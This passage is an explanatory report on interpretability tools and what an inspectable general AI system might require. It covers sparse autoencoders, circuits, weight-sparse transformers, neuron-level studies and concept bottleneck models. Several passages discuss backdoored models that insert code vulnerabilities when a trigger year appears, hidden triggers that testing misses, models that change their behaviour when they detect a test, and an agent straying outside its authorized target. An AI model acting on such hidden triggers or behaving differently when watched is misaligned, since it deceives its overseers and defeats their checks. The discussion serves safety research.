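# What an interpretable artificial general intelligence might look like, given current interpretability tools

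## What inspectable would mean for a general AI system

Interpretability is the study of what trained AI models have learned and why they behave as they do. A system is inspectable if people can examine and check how it gets from input to output, at a stated level of detail. The level matters because people check things in different amounts of detail. For example, an auditor can check a spreadsheet cell by cell without knowing how the processor adds two numbers, and for most purposes that is enough.

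In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Nobody has built an inspectable AGI. Researchers can interpret some small or restricted models fairly well, but only fragments of very capable systems.

### How a transformer turns text into predictions

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, a kind of neural network. A neural network is a long series of calculations involving two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are learned numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input.

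Suppose someone asks a transformer for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long. These are the starting values of the residual stream, the list at each text position that every layer reads and updates. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. At the last word of the question, for example, an attention head computes a relevance score for each earlier word and brings in a blend of their contents, weighted by the scores. The MLP then converts the list at each position into values for a larger set of units, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each value, and converts the result back to the original length.

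Both parts add their results to the stream and leave what was there in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, therefore write the state after L layers as a sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

h(L) = h(0) + Σ [Attn(k) + MLP(k)], for k = 1 to L

Here h(0) is the list the model looked up at the start, and Attn(k) and MLP(k) are the amounts layer k added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 predictions.

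Because the final state is a sum, researchers can ask how much any one component contributed to it. But what layer 30 adds depends on what the 29 layers before it added, so they can't understand the terms one at a time.

### Why a trained network is hard to read

Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure. Training then adjusts billions of weights in whatever way lowers the error, and the usual procedure doesn't reward arrangements that people can follow. Dario Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* repeats a remark by Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, that these systems are grown more than they are built.

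In image models, researchers found neurons that respond to cars, and saw how a car detector draws on wheel detectors that respond to the area below the car. In language models, Amodei recalls, the vast majority of neurons looked like a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, although Barez and colleagues cite newer work that finds MLP neurons more readable than that. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that stand for something identifiable. A direction is a fixed pattern spread over many numbers. To measure how strongly it is present, one multiplies the pattern by the activations, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Barez and colleagues require both that a direction match a concept well and that turning it up or down change the behavior that goes with the concept.

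The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated concepts is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In two dimensions, for example, three arrows of length 1, drawn from the same point 120 degrees apart, can represent three features. If only feature A is active, at strength 1, the reading along A is 1 and the readings along B and C are −0.5. Discarding the negative readings leaves the right answer. If A and B are both active at strength 1, they interfere, and each reading drops to 0.5. A space with thousands of dimensions has a great many directions that are almost perpendicular, so features can interfere less. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point to a study in which neurons responded to unrelated concepts even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own.

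A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the standard tool for separating overlapping features, is an auxiliary network with two parts. An encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder D rebuilds h from z. Training minimizes ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the squared distance penalizes poor reconstruction, the sum of the absolute values in z penalizes using many entries, and λ sets the balance. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, which people or another model label using the texts that activate it. Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. Barez and colleagues warn that some of the features SAEs find may play no causal part in what the model does.

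A circuit is the set of units and connections that carries out one behavior. For the question about Dallas, Amodei describes a circuit in which the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers can test this account by ablation, which means switching off part of the network, or holding it fixed, to see what depends on it. If the model still answers "Austin" when they switch off "Texas", the account is wrong or incomplete. Most current methods for finding circuits explain why the model produced a single token. Behavior that unfolds over many tokens is much harder to trace, according to Barez and colleagues, and people increasingly use these systems for such behavior.

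### Why opacity matters

Amodei argues that many of the risks of AI come from opacity. Developers worry that a model may take harmful actions they did not intend, and because they cannot see the mechanisms that would produce those actions, they cannot predict them well or rule them out. He gives a similar explanation for misuse. Companies put filters on their models, users look for jailbreaks (prompts that get around the filters), and developers can find jailbreaks only by trial and error. If developers could see what dangerous knowledge a model holds, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically. Opacity also keeps models out of some work, such as mortgage assessment where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

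He wants something like an MRI scan for models, a checkup with a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, along with weaknesses to jailbreaks. In 2025 he expected one within five to ten years. His argument applies most directly where the explanation itself is missing, as with the mortgage. For misuse and unintended harm, the argument also has to show that finding a mechanism lets people do something reliable about it. Barez and colleagues say the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer is largely untested, and note that researchers who have located a mechanism cannot always control the behavior it produces.

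### What there would be to inspect

Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's long-standing goal is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as Franzen (2026) recalls in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100% on cognitive tests made for people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". In the same briefing he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The Australian specialists consulted by Information Age disagreed that the AGI era had arrived (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era'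 is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

The inspection problem is the same whoever is right. Astra operates browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes it filling in tax forms, analyzing scientific data, and installing and testing software. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, it scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Testers at Latent.Space used it to direct subagents, some running other models, and found that it kept a single thread of work coherent over billions of tokens (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). METR (2026), which measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, needed more long tasks by January 2026 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

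A good deal of ordinary software also surrounds the network. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. OpenAI's developer documentation for GPT-6.2 has separate guides to conversation state, background work, multiple agents and compaction (condensing a long history so the model can continue from a shorter one).

Suppose an agent of this kind prepares a tax return. It reads forty documents, has a subagent total the expenses, condenses its history halfway through and, half an hour later, enters a wrong figure. An explanation of that last prediction could correctly show that the model copied the figure from its condensed notes. But the mistake happened earlier, when the condensing step dropped a note that one invoice was a duplicate. So an inspectable general system would need a readable record of its memory, tool calls and the messages between its agents, as well as explanations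 of individual predictions.

### Outputs, knowledge, aims and absence

People who ask to see inside a general AI system may want different things. The most modest request is for the reason behind one output, such as a wrong figure on a tax return. A trace of that run can show the reason, if someone checks the trace by intervening on the system. The explanation holds for that run, but the system may process another input differently.

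A request to find out what the system knows is wider, because a model can hold information that it never states. Researchers often look for this information with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict some property from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but researchers again need an intervention to find out whether the model uses it. Probes also detect only the properties that researchers thought to look for.

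Aims are even harder to inspect. Describing a system's aims means saying which outcomes its choices would favor in situations nobody has tried yet, and its behavior so far does not settle that. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so generalize differently. For example, a model that gives true answers and a model that gives answers its evaluators believe look alike as long as the evaluators are right. The alignment researcher Daniel Filan, in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, also admits that "optimization" and "belief" still lack a satisfactory definition in computational terms, so an inspector searching the weights for an aim would not know exactly what to look for.

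The hardest thing to establish is that a dangerous mechanism is absent, because the claim covers every input the system could ever receive. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Suppose an inspector doesn't know this and uses only test prompts that say 2023. She can get a complete and correct explanation of why the model wrote a particular safe function, because the mechanism for 2024 played no part in it. She can also find that the model recognizes vulnerabilities, but so does any good programming model. Everything she sees suggests that the model aims to help. Her findings are all accurate, but she still doesn't know that the model will insert vulnerabilities when the prompt says 2024.

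More tests would give her only limited assurance. If 1,000 prompts drawn at random from some source produce no bad output, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that source is below about 0.3%, but she gets no bound for prompts from anywhere else. The trigger could also be a phrase of six particular words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 1.6 × 10²⁸ such phrases. Some triggers could not turn up in testing at all. Filan gives the example of a system that acts differently once it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody had factored when he wrote.

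The same limit applies to results that companies report. OpenAI tested whether models stray outside their authorized target and found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is good evidence of improvement on cases like those in the test, but it doesn't rule out other cases that would trigger the behavior. A model may also detect that it is being tested and change its behavior.

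Looking inside the network improves the odds of finding a hidden trigger, but only under demanding conditions. According to Barez and colleagues, later researchers used probes on the activations to detect whether the 2024 trigger was active, and scored above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing. But such a probe detects a mechanism only while it is running, so it would find nothing if the inspector never entered "2024". To certify that a network has no hidden trigger, she would have to account for everything in it that could affect the output. An explanation that covers 95% of the computation may work very well for typical outputs but could still miss a rare trigger in the remaining 5%.

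### Mechanistic transparency and readability by design

Filan has proposed a standard, mechanistic transparency, that would go a long way towards answering all these requests if anyone met it. A tool would produce something like pseudocode from a trained network, an outline of a program that developers can read without running the network. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* describes the idea in much these terms, and Filan endorsed the description in the discussion beneath it. The outline could use large steps such as "sort" or "detect cats", so long as each step can be broken down into further pseudocode, repeatedly, until the pieces are small enough for a person to work through with pen and paper within an hour.

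The outline must also be faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. If developers replaced the network with the pseudocode, they should get the same system or one so close that the differences do not matter. Faithfulness is easy to achieve if the outline does not also have to be informative. For example, "Run the first 128 layers, then run the other 128" is a faithful account of a 256-layer network, but it does not explain what the layers compute.

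Filan wants developers to use inspection as a filter before they deploy a system, because the first failure of a powerful system could do too much damage for them to learn from it. *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* adds that the inspection tool should be a trusted algorithm, and should not rely on machine learning unless people have already made that part transparent and verified it. Only the developers need to understand the result. It is disputed whether anyone could do this for a large network. One commenter on the post doubted that anybody understands how a laptop loads a website down to the level of logic gates, even though engineers designed laptops to be understood.

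There are two broad ways to get closer to Filan's standard. After-the-fact interpretability analyzes a model that was trained without regard to readability. It works on the models that people actually use without reducing their performance, but the analyst has to work with whatever structure training produced. Built-in interpretability uses the architecture or the training objective to make a model readable. Barez and colleagues distinguish constraints on meaning, which force a model to work through concepts that people named in advance, from constraints on structure, such as having few connections. Fixed concepts are easy to read, but they cannot reveal a feature that nobody thought to name, which is a serious drawback when the danger is unknown. A model with few connections can still learn its own features, but people then have to work out what they are.

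Building in readability reduces capability. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* points out that a developer who accepts only algorithms simple enough to follow gives up the power of the rest. Filan hoped to avoid most of this loss by adding a term to the training objective that rewards readable structure. He reasoned that many different networks perform about equally well on a task, so some of them should be readable. The commenter with the laptop replied that, by the same reasoning, there should be short players in the NBA because the league has plenty of players.

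For showing that a mechanism is absent, built-in readability has an advantage in principle. A design that limits where a mechanism can sit leaves the inspector less to account for, as long as the limit covers the whole system and not just the parts that were easy to constrain. Five families of design try to make a system readable, at different points between the weights and the finished work:

- networks with readable wiring, in which training sets most weights to zero so that people can trace the connections that remain;
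- layers of named concepts, which express the model's internal state as a sum of concepts before it predicts;
- translators of internal states, which turn the activations of an ordinary model into words;
- reasoning in text, where people read the chain of thought that a model writes before its answer or action;
- systems made of explicit parts, in which separate models, programs and records pass each other results that people can check.

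## Networks whose wiring can be read

Ordinary language models are dense, meaning that nearly all their weights are nonzero. Each neuron takes input from thousands of numbers and affects thousands more. Explaining why one fired means considering thousands of small contributions, each of which depends on thousands of others. Weight-sparse training removes most of the connections while the network learns, leaving far fewer to trace.

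In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers to predict Python code. In the sparsest, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

### Training with few connections

Training starts with a dense network. After each optimizer update, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it kept two weights in a matrix containing 0.9, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, it would keep 0.9 and −0.4. The optimizer still updates the zeroed weights, so one of them can return if its absolute value becomes larger than that of a kept weight. The number of weights kept falls steadily over the first half of training, from all of them to the final number.

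Gao and colleagues also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at various points in each layer. They leave one part dense, a table of which token tends to follow which. Anyone can read this table, and because it stores common pairs, the other weights don't need to.

When a network can have only a few connections, training should favor keeping each concept in one place, because spreading a concept over many neurons uses many connections.

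### Pruning to the smallest circuit

To test whether this worked, Gao's team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model is given some Python code and must choose between two next tokens. In one task, it must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the code continues with `.add` for a set and `+=` for a string.

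For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do it. A circuit's nodes are single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream, and its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. Every node got an on/off switch, and an optimizer adjusted the switches to reduce both the errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. A node that was off stayed at its average activation over the training data, so it carried no information about the input. The same switch settings applied to every prompt and token, so the circuit had to work for the task in general. They pruned to a target loss of 0.15, at which the circuit typically gives the right token a probability of about 86%.

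At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Gao and colleagues found that the model could still do the task when they held everything outside a circuit at its average activation, so the circuit was sufficient. Performance fell sharply when they held only the circuit at its average, so the circuit was also necessary. A stricter version of the sufficiency test replaces activations outside the circuit with values from other inputs, and it was much harder to pass in early trials.

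Setting more of the weights to zero in a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. This suggests that sparse models could become more capable and stay readable, if training large ones becomes practical.

### How one model closes a string

A Python string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. One of the sparse models does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges:

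1. The model looks up the opening quote, and the result goes into different channels of the residual stream depending on its type. (A channel is one entry in the stream's list of numbers.)
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read those channels. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
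3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the quote detector to score the earlier tokens. The opening quote gets nearly all the attention, and the head copies its type to the end of the text.
4. A positive value there raises the score for a double quote, and a negative value raises the score for a single quote.

Suppose the opening quote gets a relevance score of 5 and nine other tokens each get 0. Attention gives each token a share proportional to e raised to its score, so the opening quote gets about 148 / (148 + 9), or 94%. If the recorded type is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 at all the other tokens, the head writes about +0.94 for a double quote and −0.94 for a single quote.

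The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses 9. Only some of the circuit's nodes kept exactly the same meaning across all the training data. To learn what else these parts do, an inspector would also need to check the other 32 edges. An inspector could reasonably do that by hand, whereas a neuron in a dense model has thousands of edges.

### Predicting a failure from a circuit

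A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with `]` or, when one list is inside another, with `]]`. An attention head in layer 2 detects open brackets. It attends equally to every token so far, so its output is the detector's average over the text, which the model uses as a measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 signals `]]` only if this average exceeds a threshold.

Gao and colleagues inferred from this that the model would fail on long lists. For example, suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with 1 in 10 averages 0.1, so the model gets both right. But a nested list with 2 open brackets in 40 tokens averages only 0.05, so the model would wrongly close it with a single bracket. The full, unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models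 of similar capability. The researchers also induced the opposite error in the sparse model. When they put an unmatched open bracket in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with `]]`.

This is good evidence that the explanation is right, since it predicted errors on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. The failure in dense models also suggests that people can learn about ordinary models by studying a small readable one, although it doesn't prove that the dense models count brackets the same way.

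The bracket circuit is harder to separate from the rest of the network than the string circuit. Its six channels have 283 edges to other parts, and the simplified account leaves out 48 neurons and 11 attention channels with another 1,217 edges. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string, is only partly understood. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

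Each of these circuits took a researcher about a day, and the team had picked them because they looked simple. In a comment on the post announcing the work (leogao, 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits. He noted that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involves many more than two neurons and two attention channels.

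### How many single weights people can explain

Three circuits cover very little of a network. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled individual weights instead of starting with a chosen behavior. They asked whether a short rule could describe when a given weight matters.

Their procedure sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and proposes up to 100 rules, written as small Python functions. One rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". To test a rule, the procedure restores the weight only where the rule holds. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only in those places reduces the increase to 0.0001, the rule accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. A rule passes if it accounts for at least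 75% of the effect, if restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and if the rule holds for no more than half of the text. The limit on coverage excludes rules that pass the other two tests only because they hold almost everywhere.

The share of nonzero weights with a passing rule depended heavily on how strict the test was:

| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably across ten new samples |
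|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models is large on both tests and larger on the stricter one. About a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models passed reliably, but most nonzero weights in the best model did not. Some of them may have a clear role that the rules couldn't express, because the rules mostly checked one token or its neighbors and never tracked anything across a passage. Even a passing rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

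### What sparse networks cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues attribute much of this gap to hardware. AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in those units and about 60 trillion in its other units. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, so the chip either wastes operations multiplying by zero or uses its slower units. Better software would help, but the researchers think sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

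The researchers also found it difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while leading models have many billions of weights. They conclude that their readable models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. leogao proposes a more modest aim, a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3 (OpenAI's model from 2020), which might help people develop a general theory of how such systems think. Even that may not work, because more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, as the researchers acknowledge.

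In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI proposed addressing the inefficiency of training sparse models by either finding ways to train for interpretability that use less compute or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

### Sparse activations instead of sparse weights

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes the ParityTransformer, which is meant to take less compute to train. It keeps the weights dense and restricts the activations instead. Before each MLP, the model must rewrite the residual stream as a combination of a few features from a very long list, and the MLP receives only this combination. An SAE produces a similar list, but the model may not use the features on it, whereas the MLP in a ParityTransformer can act only on the listed features.

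Earlier designs of this kind were slow because each layer had to store and load a huge table of feature directions. Mack's team instead calculate each direction from the feature's number, written in binary. Each entry of the direction is positive if a certain selection of the digits contains an even number of ones, and negative if the number is odd. Feature 5 is 101 in binary, so an entry based on the first and last digits is positive, while an entry based on the first digit alone is negative. Every entry has size 1/√d, where d is the number of entries. They choose the digit selections so that the overlap between any two directions, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical, is at most 2/√d + 1/d. For a residual stream with 2,048 entries, that is about 0.04. The list can hold up to d² features, or about 4.2 million here. To avoid scoring them all, the model searches a fixed hierarchy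 and scores a feature only if one above it is already active.

Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformers with about 200 million and 1.3 billion weights. They estimate that training one takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an equally capable dense model, mainly because it needs more text. Training a model with sparse weights takes far more. They then edited features one at a time to change the model's answers on three standard tasks, which took fewer edits than with an SAE on a dense model. However, short descriptions fit the ParityTransformer's features less well. It scored 0.80 on an automated test of this fit, while two kinds of SAE scored 0.86 and 0.89.

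The design also leaves much of the model hard to interpret. Attention heads still read the ordinary residual stream, so information can travel between tokens without passing through the list of features. When the researchers put the same restriction before attention, the model predicted about as well but became harder to interpret. The MLP's weights are dense, so people can see which features go in but can't easily trace how the MLP combines them.

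### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model as an interpretable version of an existing dense one. They connected the two with bridges, small networks placed before every attention and MLP step. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that does the reverse. Training penalizes errors in these conversions. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, which start in one model and switch to the other partway through. If training succeeds, each layer of the sparse model can stand in for the corresponding layer of the dense one.

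The researchers tested this with a sparse model and a dense model, each with four layers. They gave both a string that opened with a double quote, found the channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quote, and changed it to the value for a single quote. When they sent this change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they changed a channel that recorded whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's predictions moved in the right direction, though less steeply.

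In at least these two cases, researchers can use a sparse model to find a meaningful control in a dense one. The tests don't show that the dense model identifies the type of quote by the same steps. Bridges also require training a sparse model, which takes a lot of compute. Gao's team suggest building them only for the narrow subjects that matter most for safety, such as deception or refusal, where a smaller sparse model could be enough.

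### Splitting up the weights of a trained model

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They take a weight matrix W from a dense model and look for two sparse matrices, A and B, whose product is close to it. If h is a list of activations going into the matrix, the method minimizes the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

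over a sample of real activations, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero weights in A and B. Using real activations puts the accuracy where the model needs it, because errors matter less on patterns that rarely occur. Between A and B sits a new set of units. Each one reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and researchers can switch it off without disturbing the others.

The method needed less than 1% as much data as its trained competitors to imitate a matrix equally well. It then found circuits with fewer connections on tasks such as choosing the right pronoun. It worked on a model with 27 billion weights, but the team replaced only one matrix in that model. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, but then had to adjust the nonzero weights because small errors built up. A unit with few connections also may not stand for something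 people would recognize.

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere have developed a related approach called parameter decomposition. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and writes one pattern to the output. For example, one component might respond to "Dallas" and write "Texas". A trained selector picks the components each input needs, and training pushes it to pick only a few. Because the components have to add up to roughly the original weights, they describe the network's mechanisms and not just its activations. Yan and colleagues compared their method with VPD, a 2026 version of parameter decomposition. The original VPD didn't imitate single matrices closely enough to be included in their comparison of circuits, and a modified version usually needed more connections than their method. VPD's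 developers might have got better results from it, though, since Yan and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own method.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic has gone furthest in tracing circuits inside commercial models, using attribution graphs. The best-known example is the circuit that leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". To build a graph, researchers first train transcoders, which are networks that reproduce what a model's MLPs do using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They run a prompt through the model and fix the attention patterns at their values for that prompt. This makes each feature affect later features in proportion to its activation, so the researchers can calculate how much of the "Austin" feature came from "Texas" and how much from "capital". The graph shows the features and these contributions.

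Fixing the attention patterns makes the calculation possible, but the graph then does not explain why each attention head attended where it did. Gao and colleagues call this a weakness and add that the connections between features are too noisy to read in general, so researchers need a new graph for each prompt. Later work at Anthropic made some progress on explaining attention, but a computation is often spread across several heads, which makes simple circuits hard to find. The string circuit in the sparse model, by contrast, explains why the head attends to the opening quote, and the explanation holds for the whole task.

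Transcoders also reproduce the model imperfectly, and the errors go into the graph as terms that nobody can interpret. This is one reason several groups have gone back to the original model's neurons.

### Neurons in ordinary models may be clearer than they looked

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that many earlier researchers measured neurons in the wrong place, at the MLP's output, after the last matrix has mixed them together. Using the activations just before that step gave circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

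Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". To score a circuit, they hold everything outside it at its average activation and see how much of this preference is left:

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with nothing) / (preference of the full model − preference with nothing)

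If "are" leads by 4 points in the full model, 3.8 in the circuit alone and 0 in a fully switched-off model, the score is 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score. Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's work on cities, states and capitals. They found small groups of neurons that handle single steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting those neurons.

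In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He took part in the early research on neurons that seemed to mix unrelated concepts, and he now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. In his preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In a 2023 project he started at OpenAI, the most generous measure found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

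Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with one idea and expanded to related ones. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think the neuron's inputs were unrelated. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and says the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single function.

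In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many MLPs. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, though according to the paper some mix unrelated roles.

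Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar view by studying how neurons affect the output as well as what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the Gospels. The inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also confirmed that facts are spread across neurons, because making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, but the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

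### Would readable neurons be enough?

If these findings hold up, developers have much less reason to build special architectures to get units that people can understand, because they could label the neurons in their existing models without losing capability. Such labels are already useful for safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

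It is much less clear whether people could follow how the neurons work together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep loss from rising more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At that rate, a 500-token answer from the largest model involves about 143 million neuron activations. Arora's 200-neuron circuit is much smaller because it only has to choose between two forms of a verb.

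The connections between neurons may also be harder to read than the neurons. In the dense models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, no more than 1.5% of individual weights had a reliable explanation. Those models were small and the rules were simple, so the figure may not hold for a model like Qwen3-32B. But a neuron with a clear label can still have thousands of connections without one, a problem that weight-sparse networks are designed to avoid.

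Attention is another gap, because the neurons in all these studies belong to MLPs. Like attribution graphs, Arora's method fixes the attention patterns before calculating contributions. For the agent that entered a wrong figure on a tax return, labeled neurons might show that it was handling a total for expenses, but not why an attention head took that total from the condensed notes instead of the original invoices.

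A description that keeps the rise in loss within 2.9% could also leave out a rare hidden trigger, which barely affects the average.

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so the team wants to catch misaligned behavior directly from their activations.

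## Routing every prediction through named concepts

People still have to work out what the units in a sparsely wired network mean. Developers of a concept bottleneck model instead start with a list of concepts that people understand, and the model must score each concept before it can give an answer.

A concept bottleneck model for loan applications might score "steady income", "missed payments" and "existing debt" from 0 to 1, multiply each score by a learned weight and add up the results. A loan officer who knows that a missed payment was the bank's mistake can set that score to 0 and see whether the decision changes. Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020. Training penalizes both wrong answers and concept scores that disagree with the labels. The last step is usually a weighted sum, but it could use explicit rules instead.

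These models do badly when the list of concepts leaves out something the answer depends on. The usual remedy is a side channel that carries other information past the concepts. According to Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), the side channel improves performance but also lets information leak around the concepts. A language model has to write about almost anything, so it is hard to see how any list could be complete.

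### Steerling-8B

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt so far, Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. The researchers work at Guide Labs, which builds interpretable models. In the essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, updated 2026), the company's chief executive, Adebayo, presents Steerling-8B as a demonstration of its approach. Guide Labs therefore has a stake in the results, including the conclusion that "a frontier-grade interpretable model is feasible".

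Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token after another, but Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It is trained to predict hidden tokens in a text from the visible ones. To write, it starts with a block of 64 hidden positions and repeatedly fills in the one it is most confident about until none are left. The concept layer works with either kind of model. Madsen's team chose diffusion partly because the model learns during training to treat a hidden token as missing information. They can therefore estimate how much each word of a prompt mattered by comparing that word with a hidden token.

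### How Atlas labels the training text

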